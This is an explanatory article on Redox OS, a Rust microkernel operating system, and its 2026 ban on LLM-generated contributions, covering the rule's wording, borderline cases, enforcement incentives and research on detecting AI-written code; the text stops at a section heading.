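# The Redox OS ban on contributions generated by large language models

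## Redox OS and how an open-source project accepts changes

Redox OS is a free, Unix-like operating system that a small community of programmers has been building since 2015. In March 2026 the project banned any contribution generated by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and code and then writes both on request. A contribution is anything that a member or an outsider submits to the project, including code, documentation, bug reports and descriptions of changes.

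Several better-known projects have faced the same choice. NetBSD and Zig have their own bans, while Linux accepts AI-generated code (code that a model wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards) under conditions. How much such a rule helps or hurts a project depends a good deal on how the project takes in work from strangers and how many people it has available to review that work.

### The system and the people behind it

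Jeremy Soller, an engineer at the computer maker System76, published the first Redox code on 20 April 2015. Redox's developers write the system in Rust wherever they can, and its name is a play on the language's, since rusting is a redox reaction. Rust appeals to operating system developers because its compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, rejects many of the memory errors that cause crashes and security holes in programs written in older languages such as C.

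"Unix-like" means that Redox follows the conventions of Unix, the system from around 1970 whose design Linux and the BSD family also follow. This makes it easier to reuse existing software. Redox OS aims for source compatibility with most Linux and Unix programs, so a program should run on Redox once somebody recompiles it. If the program calls a function that Redox still lacks, somebody has to write that function first.

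Redox OS's main design decision is to use a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with the processor's highest privileges and controls everything else. Linux puts device drivers, file systems and networking inside its kernel. A microkernel contains little more than the software that must run at that level, and the rest runs as ordinary programs with fewer privileges. If a driver crashes, the kernel can survive, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver gains less access to the system. This design is slower because requests that would stay inside Linux's kernel have to travel between separate programs. The project describes the trade-off as more stability and security for a small loss of performance.

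Besides the kernel, the project maintains a file system, a C library (relibc), a display server (Orbital), a package manager and many other components. It also depends on upstream software, which is software made by other projects that Redox builds with or ships, such as the Rust compiler. By May 2024, Redox had also adopted a terminal, a file manager and a text editor from COSMIC, the desktop that System76 develops.

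According to Redox OS's *FAQ*, the software is of alpha or beta quality and not ready for daily use, and version 1.0 will come once the developers consider all the system's programming interfaces stable. The latest numbered release, 0.9.0, dates from September 2024, but work has continued steadily. *Redox gets Go, GIMP, and more* (2026), by Holwerda for the technology site OSnews, reported that in October 2026 the developers got the official Go compiler and the image editor GIMP running, and that YouTube now works. In *Another month of Redox improvements*, Holwerda (2026) counted Redox among the few alternative systems that might one day be a contender for general use. Holwerda is an avowed admirer, but Andrew Tanenbaum, who wrote the earlier microkernel system MINIX, similarly concluded in 2025 that Redox had real potential but was not yet ready.

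By September 2024, 97 people had contributed to Redox's main repository, the store of code from which developers assemble the system. That total covers nine years and includes anyone who ever corrected a line, so the number working in a given month is probably much smaller. But it leaves out people who worked only on the kernel, relibc or other parts with their own repositories. The February 2025 version of Redox OS's *Contributing to Redox* shows more clearly how little attention the developers have to spare. They ask anyone who files an issue (a bug report or feature request) on GitLab, the site that hosts the code, to post the link in the project's chat as well. Most of them do not keep GitLab open, they explain, and its email notifications arrive mixed with service messages and spam, so without the reminder they might forget the issue. They also ask contributors to put their chat names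 on their GitLab profiles so that the team can recognise them.

Some of the project's money comes from NLnet, a Dutch foundation that supports open-source software. NLnet pays the Redox OS Nonprofit to carry out defined pieces of work. NLnet's *Redox OS Unix-style Signals* began in April 2024 and covered signals, the short messages by which Unix programs interrupt or stop one another. Two more grants started in June 2025. NLnet's *Capability-based security for Redox* funds a new way of representing open files as capabilities, which are tokens that carry permission to use one particular resource. NLnet's *io_uring-like IO for Redox* aims to reduce the microkernel's speed penalty with ring buffers, queues in memory through which drivers, system services and applications can pass requests and data with less overhead. A fourth grant, NLnet's *Virtualized Redox*, started in June 2026 and should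 make the system usable as a secure host for web services inside a virtual machine. The money for it comes from the European Commission and the Swiss government. All four grants are for features, and their stated purposes don't include reviewing contributions from strangers, so someone has to do that work in their remaining time.

### From a contributor's computer to the main code

Redox's MIT licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and publish the result, even in a commercial product. It requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, and contributions to Redox generally come under the same terms. The developers say in Redox OS's *General Questions* that they chose the licence for the freedom it leaves to others. Licensing the code this way works only if contributors had the right to offer it, and some projects ask them to confirm this in a short statement called the Developer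 Certificate of Origin.

The licence does not give anyone a right to have a change included in Redox itself. That decision belongs to the maintainers, who review contributions and accept or reject them. They routinely turn work down, and Redox OS's *Developer FAQ* has an entry for people who want to keep a change the project did not accept in a separate repository on the Redox GitLab. The maintainers can also refuse whole classes of work. Well before the rule on LLMs, the project told web developers that it accepted no JavaScript for its website, regardless of quality.

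Suppose a programmer wants to run a favourite Linux program on Redox and finds that relibc lacks a function the program needs. The project lists this kind of job among the tasks for people who know Rust but have never worked on an operating system. The programmer checks for an existing issue and perhaps asks in the chat whether anybody is already working on it. A missing function doesn't need the formal proposal, or "request for comments", that a change to the system's architecture would. The programmer then downloads the build system, compiles Redox and writes the function. The project asks for code that is readable, commented and well documented. It also asks contributors to "rebase" before submitting, which means replaying their work on top of the latest version so that it fits whatever other people have changed in the meantime. Up to this point the contributor has done nearly all the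 work, and if the idea turns out to be bad, the maintainers have lost only a few minutes in the chat.

The contributor has no permission to alter the main code, so they submit the change as a merge request. *Merge Requests*, a lesson from the German computing network HPC.NRW, describes the steps on GitLab. The contributor makes a personal copy of the project, edits it, and asks for the edits to be merged into the original. GitHub, the larger rival site, calls this a "pull request". Sending one takes a few clicks, but the project's maintainers then have to spend time dealing with it.

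Many projects first check changes through continuous integration, in which a server compiles every proposed change and runs tests on it. The *Guidelines for Contributors* of Mbed TLS, a library for encrypted connections, require every change to pass these tests before it is accepted. Servo's *Making a Pull Request* tells contributors to Servo, a browser engine also written in Rust, to run a formatter and a tidiness check themselves before they submit. Redox's automation was less complete in early 2025. Redox OS still suggested that contributors format their own code until the server could do it, and it listed better automated testing as a job for experienced developers. Such tests take little effort to run once written, but they catch only the problems their author thought of. The new relibc function could compile and pass every test but still mishandle a rare input.

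A person has to find that out. A careful reviewer would compare the function with the Unix standard it is supposed to follow, and would look hardest at any block of code labeled "unsafe", where Rust's compiler suspends some of its checks. A C library needs such blocks because C programs pass it raw memory addresses that the compiler cannot verify. The reviewer writes comments, the contributor revises, and the reviewer reads the code again. At Servo, a core contributor reviews every request, including those from other core contributors, and either merges it or asks for changes. Mbed TLS requires two trusted reviewers, followed by a gatekeeper who merges the change. It names reviewers' time as its most common bottleneck and concludes that the process should suit the reviewers first. A security library can justify more scrutiny than an experimental operating system can, but a project of Redox's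 size is, if anything, more likely to be short of qualified reviewers.

Review burden is the time maintainers spend judging contributions, including those they reject. A bad change can take as long to review as a good one, or longer, since the reviewer has to work out what is wrong and explain it. According to *ai policy*, one open-source project's published rules on AI, maintainers would often review anything at all, partly because someone who had spent hours on a change was showing interest and might stay for years. The policy argues that new tools move effort from the person who writes a change to the person who reviews it. Maintainers can then infer much less from a long, orderly merge request about how much its sender cares or understands.

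If the maintainers are satisfied, merging the function takes seconds. The contributor may never come back, but whoever maintains relibc has to answer bug reports about the function and adapt it when the interfaces around it change, as they still do in a system that has not reached version 1.0. Redox has a visible backlog of this work, and the project directs experienced developers to search the code for notes left by earlier authors, such as FIXME, UNOPTIMIZED and REWRITEME.

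### What coding models can do

By late 2026, LLMs often complete substantial programming tasks, so Redox's ban should not be read as a judgment that they cannot program. They work as agents, editing files, compiling them, running tests, reading the error messages and trying again for hours or days. In a recent case very close to Redox's own field, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distributions CentOS and Rocky Linux, used OpenAI's Codex agent to build Ginux, a kernel mostly in Rust that runs Linux programs without any part of the Linux kernel. Kurtzer set the architecture, requirements and acceptance criteria, and left the implementation, testing and debugging to the agent. According to Linuxiac's *CentOS Founder Builds Linux-Compatible Rust Kernel with AI in Just 11 Days* (2026), the agent produced about 139,000 lines of code and tests that Kurtzer kept.

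Ginux can start Rocky Linux 10 as far as its ordinary background services, and it runs some Linux programs without modification. It covers 375 of the system calls that Linux programs use to request services from the kernel. Of these, 82 are complete, 245 are partial, and 48 are deliberately refused. Kurtzer describes it as a research prototype whose networking, file systems and security still need a lot of work, and it runs mainly in virtual machines. An expert directed the work and had tests to guide it, so Ginux is a poor indication of what a newcomer would get from a single prompt. For the maintainers of a small project, though, the quantity of code may matter as much as its quality. At 500 lines an hour, which would be quick for kernel code, one reviewer would need 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, to read through code that was produced in eleven days.

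## What the Redox rule says and how it was adopted

In September 2025 the Redox contribution guide did not mention LLMs. The developers welcomed logos, icons and wallpapers from people who could not program, and promised to "try to find a way to use anything you have to offer". Within six months the guide had a rule against LLM-generated contributions, under which the maintainers immediately close some submissions.

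### From the guide to the news

The earliest firm date for the rule is 10 March 2026, when pjmlp posted *Redox OS has adopted a Certificate of Origin policy* (2026) to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The headline also included "a strict no-LLM policy", so both policies were in place by then. "Has adopted" suggests a recent change, but the developers could have made it any time after September 2025.

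The post drew 190 votes and 156 comments. Some commenters welcomed the rule because it would spare maintainers work. Others thought it would hurt Redox: hagen8 predicted that the developers would either change the policy eventually or get very slow. Another, baq, called the ban ethically good but technically irresponsible, since leading security researchers were already using LLMs to find serious flaws and the same models could presumably help fix them. Several people asked how anyone would enforce such a rule.

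On 11 March, the French developers' site Developpez.com covered the ban in *Redox Os Bans Llms, Debian Procrastinates* (2026), which contrasted Redox's firmness with Debian, a far larger project that had avoided taking a position. OSnews quoted the rule in full, with only the comment "Excellent news," in an item listed in its *Redox OS Archive*.

Redox's developers announced the rule in their report on March's work. OSnews' *Redox sees another months of improvements* (2026), dated 9 April, listed the policy among the topics the site had already covered. The blog post *Redox OS Draws a Line* (2026) came out a day later, when the rule was at least a month old. It described the policy as about the seventh item in the report, among news about graphics, a new processor scheduler and kernel deadlock detection.

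Some of the coverage described the rule inexactly. Phoronix's *Redox OS establishes AI policy to forbid contributions made using LLMs* (2026) summarised it as refusing contributions "relying on" such models. That wording would cover a programmer who asked a model to explain an error message and then wrote the fix alone. OSnews mentioned only code in its headline, but the rule also applies to bug reports and descriptions of changes.

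Neither OSnews nor the blog identified who wrote the rule or described a vote or debate that led to it, so it is unclear whether one person or the whole team made the decision.

The rule was very likely still in force in the autumn of 2026, although the evidence is indirect. OSnews continued to summarise Redox's monthly reports, and its items on the work done from April to September mention no repeal, exception or softening. Those items are short and mostly technical, so OSnews could have left out a small change of wording. It probably would have reported a reversal, since it had given the ban its own item.

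### The certificate of origin

Redox OS now lists three statements that people agree to when they contribute, and these are probably the certificate in the Hacker News headline. Contributors declare that they own the copyright in their changes, that they submit the changes under the project's licence with no additional requirements, and that they understand the changes "in full" and will be able to respond to review comments.

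The statement about copyright raises a legal question that was central for NetBSD and QEMU. The statement about understanding relates more to everyday code review, and the standard Developer Certificate of Origin has no equivalent. A person who submits a model's output without understanding it makes a false declaration, and this would be true even if Redox had no rule on LLMs.

The LLM rule excludes generated code even when the contributor understands it. If an expert has a model write a driver, studies every line and can defend each choice to a reviewer, the expert can truthfully declare a full understanding of the code, but the rule still excludes the driver. In pjmlp's thread, lifis argued for a narrower policy. Contributors would disclose precisely how they used AI, and a good programmer would review the result. The project would ban people who hid their use of AI or answered a reviewer's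 question with "I don't know, the AI did it like that".

### The wording

The rule is 61 words long and begins with a general prohibition: Redox OS "does not accept contributions generated by LLMs". This is a full ban, a rule that rejects AI-generated contributions whatever their quality. Even a generated change that fixes a real bug and passes every test is unacceptable.

The developers did not define "generated". They did not specify whether it includes partly generated work, or set a minimum amount of model output for the ban to apply. They also named only LLMs, noting that people sometimes call them "AI". The guide has long asked for wallpapers and icons, but people don't usually call a dedicated image generator a language model, so it is unclear whether the ban covers its output. The developers of AerynOS, a Linux distribution in alpha, adopted their own ban in the same month and avoided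 this problem by listing artwork alongside code, documentation and issues, according to Linuxiac's *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs*.

The developers then state that the policy "is not open to discussion". They can still change their minds later, and presumably they didn't mean to rule that out. In practice, the clause means that maintainers don't have to defend the ban each time they close a merge request, which would take up much of the time that closing it saved. It also leaves contributors no obvious way to argue that a particular case deserves different treatment.

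The penalty for "any content submitted that is clearly labelled as LLM-generated" is closure. Taken literally, a label is something that a person or a tool attaches, such as a contributor's note in the description saying "I used a model for this" or a line in which a coding agent names itself as co-author. On this reading, the maintainers don't have to investigate whether a model was used before they close the request.

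Several readers took the phrase more loosely, to mean work that a model obviously generated. A commenter in pjmlp's thread, algoth1, asked what would count as "clearly llm generated", leaving out the word "labelled". The blog post *Redox OS Draws a Line* also took the rule to target low-effort work that a maintainer can recognise as generated, such as a grand but empty description from somebody new to the project. The literal reading fits the words better, but the looser one may be closer to what maintainers would do in practice, since they can close a poor merge request for any reason.

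A bracketed phrase extends the penalty to "issues, merge requests, and merge request descriptions". Issues matter because a developer may spend an evening trying to reproduce a nonexistent bug from a generated report. GitLab has no way to close a description separately, so a maintainer who applies the rule to one has to close the whole merge request, even if a person wrote all the code. The contributor could presumably try again with a new description, but the rule doesn't guarantee that.

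The list begins with "including", so it is probably not complete. Documentation sent as a merge request is covered either way. Replies to a reviewer and the short messages that programmers attach to each saved change also seem to count as submitted content. A question in the project's chat is less clearly covered.

### Closure and banning

The penalty depends mostly on whether the contributor is honest. If someone labels a patch as generated, the developers close that submission, but the contributor can still send something else. The developers reserved bans for "any attempt to bypass this policy", so someone who removes the label and presents the same patch as their own work risks being excluded from the project.

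The word "attempt" means the deception doesn't have to succeed. The developers also wrote that an attempt "will result" in a ban, which leaves no room for a warning or a lighter penalty on a first offence. They didn't specify how long a ban lasts, who decides on it, whether it covers the chat as well as GitLab, or how a person might appeal.

These two penalties leave a gap. A student who has never read the guide might submit a generated patch without a label, not realizing that anyone would want one. The general prohibition applies, so the maintainers should not merge the patch. But the patch is not "clearly labelled", and it is hard to bypass a policy one doesn't know about, so the case fits neither penalty. A maintainer who suspected that the patch was generated could still decline it in the ordinary way. The certificate may narrow this gap if contributors have to read it before they submit,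 since they would be more likely to notice the rule too.

Other projects have written more procedure into their policies. Redox's rule is much quicker to apply than that of LibreLane, a chip-design tool, but also much less forgiving. LibreLane's *Large Language Model Contribution Policy* tells maintainers to assume good faith, because a contributor is more likely to have overlooked the policy than to have defied it. A maintainer who judges that a contribution breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply, then asks for changes or closes the request, depending on how serious the violation is. Where time allows, maintainers are encouraged to help the person make the contribution acceptable. Contributors may lose the right to contribute only for repeated and deliberate violations.

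The-Ludwig, another commenter in pjmlp's thread, worried that a rule nobody can enforce puts honest people at a disadvantage. The literal reading of "clearly labelled" gives this worry some support, because the maintainers are certain to close work whose author discloses LLM use but will close undisclosed work only if they detect it. The incentive to be honest therefore depends on how likely detection is.

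### Reasons, exceptions and existing code

The rule includes no reasons. OSnews and the blog quoted no Redox developer about it, and none of the top comments on Hacker News came from anyone claiming to speak for the project. Jeremy Soller has given reasons for a similar rule at COSMIC, but they may not all apply to Redox.

Outsiders offered their own explanation, which was the burden of reviewing such contributions. In pjmlp's thread, ptnpzwqd argued that a patch no longer proves its sender's effort, and *ai policy* makes a similar argument. They added that even if the models wrote consistently good code, maintainers would still have to check a stranger's work closely, and might finish sooner by using the same tools themselves.

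A month later *Redox OS Draws a Line* made much the same case and presented it as the real reason for the policy. That is plausible for a small project whose developers already struggle to keep track of new issues, but it is still a guess about their motives. They might equally have acted out of worries about copyright, dislike of the technology or a wish to train new programmers, and each of these motives would suggest different answers in borderline cases. AerynOS's developers, by comparison, stated their reasons, which according to Linuxiac were concerns about ethics, the environment, the law and quality.

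The rule has no test for AI-assisted work, meaning work that a person wrote with some help from a model, such as search, explanation or checking. It also lacks stated reasons that could help maintainers judge such work. A maintainer could ignore a single suggested line if the concern was review burden, because the line adds no review time, but might want to know where even a short passage came from if the concern was copyright.

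The rule has no exception for translation or for disabled people who use a model to dictate or tidy up their text. The AerynOS ban, by contrast, exempts translation and allows for possible exceptions for accessibility. AFNix's *AI Usage Policy*, which covers the projects AFNix hosts, excludes anything that contains AI-generated content or derives from it, but allows screen readers and speech-to-text software that leave the author in full creative control.

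The rule also contains nothing about code that Redox had already merged. The developers set no cut-off date and did not commit to searching the existing code for generated passages or removing any they find. Since the rule is about what the project accepts, the natural reading is that it applies only to new contributions.

The rule also has little bearing on upstream software. Redox's contributors usually bring in an outside program by writing a recipe, a file that defines how to build it. The recipe is the contribution, so if a person wrote it by hand, it satisfies the rule even if a model wrote half of the program that the recipe fetches. On Hacker News, hparadiz was "100% certain" that software Redox relies on already contained LLM-written code. Even if that is true, it doesn't break the rule.

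As written, the Redox rule bans generated patches from the project's own maintainers as well as from newcomers. A commenter called lukaslalinsky predicted that maintainers of other projects would instead use LLMs themselves but ban contributors from doing so, because they cannot judge how well a stranger has guided the model.

### Five test cases

The table below applies the rule's wording to five submissions that a Redox maintainer might plausibly receive.

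| Submission | Result under the wording |
|---|---|
| A driver patch that a model wrote | Settled: not acceptable |
| Hand-written code with one line of AI autocomplete | Not settled |
| A bug report that a model translated into English | Not settled |
| A hand-written fix for a bug that a model found | Settled: acceptable |
| A generated patch that a person then rewrote | Not settled |

The rule was plainly made for cases like the driver patch. If a contributor gives a model the manual for a network chip and submits the resulting driver with a note explaining how it was made, the maintainers will close the request, however well the driver works. They would do the same even if the contributor had supervised the model as carefully as Kurtzer did for his Ginux kernel. A contributor who leaves out the note and claims to have written the driver is attempting to bypass the policy, and the penalty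 is a ban.

It is harder to tell whether the rule covers autocomplete. A programmer might write 200 lines of relibc by hand and accept the editor's suggestion for the rest of one line. If the suggestion came from an ordinary completion tool that looks up the names of existing functions, no LLM was involved and the rule doesn't apply. But many editors now get their suggestions from an LLM, in which case a model generated part of the contribution. The answer then depends on whether "contributions generated by LLMs" refers to the contribution as a whole or to each part of it.

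In pjmlp's thread, aleph_minus_one, who leaned against AI in general, raised this case and asked whether the policy restricted which editor plugins people may have installed. Other projects have opposite rules on this. LibreLane expressly exempts short, rote completions. DebOps (2026), a project for managing Debian servers, counts autocomplete as LLM output, but otherwise treats LLMs like any other tool as long as contributors understand and take responsibility for their work. A Redox maintainer would probably never hear about the line, but a conscientious contributor can't tell whether mentioning it would get the other 199 lines rejected.

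aleph_minus_one also gave the example of a translated bug report. A user in Brazil might find that Redox crashes when a certain USB device is plugged in, write down the steps in Portuguese and have a model translate them into English. The model would then have written all the English text, though every fact came from the user. The rule explicitly covers issues and has no exemption for translation, so a strict maintainer could close the report. A more lenient one could argue that the model only translated a report that a person wrote.

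In the meantime, a user who notes that a model translated their report may have it closed, while leaving out the note may look like an attempt to bypass the policy. Writing in imperfect English would be safer, and such a report would hardly stand out, since Redox's own guide is not always idiomatic. But that is hard for someone who knows little English, and Redox also loses out if the user gives up and the crash goes unreported.

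The wording more clearly permits fixing a bug that a model found. For example, a programmer asks a model to look for mistakes in the kernel, and it points to a place where two processes could each wait forever for the other. The programmer confirms the problem, then writes the fix, the test and the description without further help. The rule applies only to contributions and submitted content, and none of what the programmer submits is generated. Phoronix's phrase, "relying on" LLMs, would exclude this fix, but Redox did not use that phrase. AFNix explicitly tolerates AI in debugging, whereas a Redox contributor has to infer the permission from the lack of a prohibition. Pasting the model's own account of the bug into an issue would still break the rule, because that account is generated text.

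Redox's wording sets no point at which a rewritten AI-generated patch becomes the contributor's own work. A patch is still AI-generated in the usual sense if the contributor only renamed some variables and corrected the comments. But if the contributor read the model's version, closed it and wrote a new one with a different structure, most people would call the result the contributor's own work, even though the idea came from a model. DebOps holds that rewriting does not change where a piece of work came from, and AFNix's bar on derived work leads to a similar result. The Redox rule has no equivalent provision.

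Motive could matter in this case, unlike in the others. One programmer might rewrite a generated patch because its design was poor, and another might change it just enough to hide that it was generated, yet their patches could be nearly identical. The second programmer would be subject to a ban, because disguising generated code is a fairly clear attempt to bypass the policy. The first may not have broken the rule.

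## Whether Redox can enforce the ban

The main objection to the rule, which Hacker News readers raised as soon as they saw it, is that reviewers cannot reliably tell who or what wrote a patch. A maintainer receives some code, a description and perhaps a few replies to questions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that reviewers in general work from what they can see, without complete knowledge of how a person and a model produced it. If a contributor submits a good generated patch and does not disclose its origin, the maintainers may have no reason to suspect anything. LibreLane chose a different policy partly for this reason, conceding that a blanket ban would be "likely unenforceable".

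In the Hacker News thread, a commenter complained that their fix for zigimg, an image library for the Zig language, would never get into the original project because an LLM had written it. Someone replied that the maintainers had already merged it, and someone else noted that the pull request did not mention an LLM. It is unclear from the thread whether zigimg has a ban of its own, but if it does, its maintainers broke it without knowing.

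### What the ban can still do

Defenders of the ban mostly accept that some generated work will get through. *Redox OS Draws a Line* agreed that nobody can reliably identify such work and called the rule "enforceable-enough". A Hacker News commenter argued that critics were confusing enforcement with prevention. Most laws don't prevent every violation, which is why they carry penalties.

The ban's most practical benefit is that maintainers can close obvious cases without an argument. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the rules on generative AI at 67 open-source projects. They concluded that a ban spares maintainers from deciding in each review whether to accept AI-generated work. The drawback is that fewer people can take part.

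*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value generated work, and found 1,786 up to July 2026. Of these, 291 were sent by 256 people to Click, a Python library for command-line programs, where maintainers have cited a complete ban on generative AI. Click's maintainers merged none of them. So a ban does not stop people from sending generated work, but maintainers can dispose of it quickly. In the whole sample, half of the rejected requests were closed within about six hours. That figure barely changes when Click and the other project with hundreds of cases are excluded, so maintainers can evidently work this fast under other policies too.

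The ban also lets honest people know what the project wants. Those who respect it will write the patch by hand or go elsewhere, so the maintainers don't have to detect anything. *Redox OS Draws a Line* gives this effect some importance, describing the policy as a signal to people who want to understand the system. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured how many people the rule has put off or persuaded to change how they work.

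Finally, the rule gives maintainers a clear reason to ban someone whose deception is discovered, perhaps because the person mentions it elsewhere, as the zigimg commenter did. A capable model can save a lot of work even for someone who studies the result closely, so fooling the reviewers probably takes less effort than one Hacker News reader thought. That reader expected it to take more effort than complying, since the contributor would have to understand the code well enough to discuss it.

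How much the objection matters depends on the developers' unstated motives. If they wanted to save review time, missing a generated patch that passes for careful human work does little harm, because it takes about as long to review as a human patch. If they were worried about copyright, every generated patch they miss leaves the copyright problem in the code.

### The incentive to hide

Someone who already has a generated patch for Redox can label it, hide where it came from, or put it aside and write the change by hand. Redox is certain to close a labelled patch, so they gain no more by submitting it with a label than by not submitting it.

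To compare this with hiding, let V be the value to the contributor of having the patch accepted, and m the probability that the maintainers accept it if they don't discover its origin. Let p be the probability that they do discover it, and B the cost to the contributor of a ban. Hiding then has an expected value of (1 − p)mV − pB. Since labelling is worth zero, hiding beats it when

(1 − p)mV > pB.

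Equivalently, p must be below mV / (mV + B). With V = 10, m = 0.3 and B = 20, in arbitrary units, the threshold is 3/23, or about 13%. If the contributor expects a 5% chance of detection, hiding is worth 1.85. At 30% it is worth −3.9, and a purely self-interested person would be better off labelling the patch or dropping it.

The threshold varies a lot with B. For someone who wants a single patch merged and has no other interest in Redox, B might be 1, and hiding is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 75%. For a regular contributor who would lose years of standing, B might be 100, and the threshold falls to about 3%. A ban is therefore the weakest deterrent for the people maintainers know least about. It also works only if the project can recognise a banned person who returns, which one Hacker News commenter considered the real difficulty.

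Writing the change by hand takes effort, C, but carries no risk of a deserved ban. If h is the probability that maintainers accept the handwritten version, its expected value is hV − C. Suppose h is also 0.3 and the chance of detection is 5%. Writing by hand is then better than hiding only if C is below 1.15. If help from the maintainers raised h to 0.5, that limit would rise to 3.15. Helping newcomers get their own work accepted can therefore reduce the temptation to hide, although it takes up time that the ban was perhaps meant to save.

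The calculation leaves out honesty, and many people would not lie to a volunteer project whatever the odds. It also leaves out the satisfaction of learning how an operating system works, and reputation, since a ban could hurt someone's standing with other projects or employers. The risk also grows with repetition, so a 5% chance of detection per patch becomes a 64% chance of at least one detection over 20 patches, if the chances are independent. But contributors don't know p, and those who assume that nobody can detect generated code may hide it even when the real odds are against them.

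Punishing labelling may also leave maintainers with less information. Suppose a project instead accepts labelled patches with probability q, as Linux and Rust do under certain conditions. Labelling is then worth qV. In the example, with q = 0.2, hiding is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below about 4%. If labelled patches are accepted as often as unlabelled ones, hiding has no advantage, even if detection is impossible.

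Contributors may not disclose generated code, even where a project allows it, if they expect the label to count against them. Moritz (2026) raised this concern in July on a Haskell mailing list. Moritz argued that if a project considers LLM-assisted work less than fully acceptable even when the contributor meets every other requirement, disclosure records where the work came from but also singles it out as work the project doesn't really want.

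Reviewers do not always react to a label that way. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, with randomly assigned notes on whether the author had used AI. The notes had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. Three earlier studies had found a penalty, but in one of them, at a large Chinese technology company, it came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Of the Microsoft participants, 97.8% used AI to generate code. Redox is a very different setting, and its written rule penalizes labelled contributions regardless of the reviewer's attitude.

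Few contributors disclose their use of AI. They declared it at the outset in 13.9% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These pull requests had already annoyed a maintainer, so they may not be typical. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked for disclosures at 8 mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which ask for them. At the median project, 4.56% of the year's pull requests included one. The true rate of AI use is unknown but presumably much higher. Dropping the penalty would remove one reason to hide AI use, but it probably wouldn't make disclosure routine.

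### How well detection works

Most maintainers seem to judge by eye. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, maintainers marked 97.5% of the requests without a bot. They cited a model's signature or leftover message in only 7 cases, while in 117 their only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated. Contributors protested in 4.1% of cases, and some denied using AI. The rate of false accusations could be higher or lower, because some of those who protested may have been lying and some innocent newcomers may have left without protesting.

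Software for detecting generated code had serious weaknesses in 2025. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven prose detectors on code and found that they performed poorly because code is structured differently. *Droid* (2025), which introduced a large collection of code for training and testing detectors, reported that two existing detectors caught many generated samples designed to fool them but were poor at recognising human-written code. Mistaking a person's work for a model's is the more serious error for a project that bans people for deception.

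Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, got better results against recent models. They trained one copy of a small language model on human-written files and another on machine-written files. For each token (a word or part of one) in a file, their detector compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to it. In one version, another network weighs these comparisons in blocks of 16 lines before giving the file a score.

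Xu and colleagues tested the detector on 2,541 human files and 11,773 files that a model had written or altered, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human files. At that threshold, it caught 84% of files written entirely by four models that were not used in its training, including Kimi-K2.6. It caught only 9% to 32% of files that mixed human and generated code, depending on how the model had contributed, and 14% of the mixed files in an outside benchmark. The researchers call their main results an upper bound on what a real user should expect.

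The detector wrongly flagged 0.55% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few programmers had help from large language models. None of the 133 Rust files caused a false alarm, but with so few files the true rate for Rust could still be about 2%. The false alarm rate rose to about 9% when the detector had to point to particular 16-line blocks. That matters for Redox because many merge requests change only a few lines of a file.

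An 84% chance of detection is above the 13% threshold in the earlier example and would deter any self-interested contributor, while a 9% chance would not. But Redox's developers have not announced that they use a detector, and banning someone based on a score would be harsh. The chance that a patch whose LLM origin is hidden leads to a ban is therefore probably well below the detector's success rate.

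False alarms are a bigger problem when hidden generated work is rare. If 20 of 1,000 single-file merge requests were wholly generated, a detector with a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 17 generated requests and 10 human ones, so more than a third of its flags would be false alarms. If 200 of the requests were generated, it would flag 168 of those and 8 human ones, and fewer than one in twenty flags would be false alarms. A maintainer who doesn't know how common generated submissions are can't tell which case applies.

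Good results on one set of code may not carry over to another. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, compared three dedicated detectors with eight general-purpose LLMs on solutions to 18 programming problems. Two of the detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled almost everything AI-generated, including the human solutions. With a simple prompt, the best LLM, GPT-5-mini, was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the code. With a more detailed prompt, it became much worse at recognising human work. Djire's sample was small, included no Rust and used code from models that are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current accuracy. But Xu and colleagues also tested DetectCodeGPT on newer code, and it caught 0.4% of the generated files when they limited false alarms to 1%.

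Beginners may be at particular risk of a false accusation. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), LLMs estimated how likely it was that a model had written answers to two programming exercises. Real student code averaged 59.5 on the first exercise and 73.1 on the second, while generated code averaged 80 to 86 on the first. Anyone who treated a score above 50 as proof would wrongly accuse many students. A newcomer's patch for Redox might resemble the students' code more than code from an established repository.

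Detection is more promising for issues and merge request descriptions. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading LLMs recognise AI-written prose with almost no false positives. One model can check 1,000 documents for $27, which even a small project could afford. But bug reports are often full of error messages and shorter than the essays and news articles that people usually test detectors on. Even with a correct result, Redox would still have to decide what to do about a report that a person wrote in Portuguese and a model translated.

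### Closures and bans at Redox so far

There are no publicly reported closures or bans at Redox under this rule. *Redox OS Draws a Line* mentioned none, though it appeared only about a month after the rule. Some closures may well have happened since. A closed merge request on the project's own GitLab could go unnoticed, and the developers might prefer not to name anyone they banned. They haven't published a count of generated submissions from before or after March 2026, so it is impossible to tell whether the rule has saved them time.

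Redox could make deception easier to prove by asking about LLMs in every merge request, as COSMIC does with its required confirmation. Contributors could then hardly claim not to know the rule, and a false answer would be a clear attempt to bypass it. One Hacker News commenter wanted contributors to print the certificate of origin, add a statement that they had used no LLM, sign it and send it by post. Another replied that nobody would contribute under such a system, and that it would still guarantee nothing.

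### Accepting work only from trusted people

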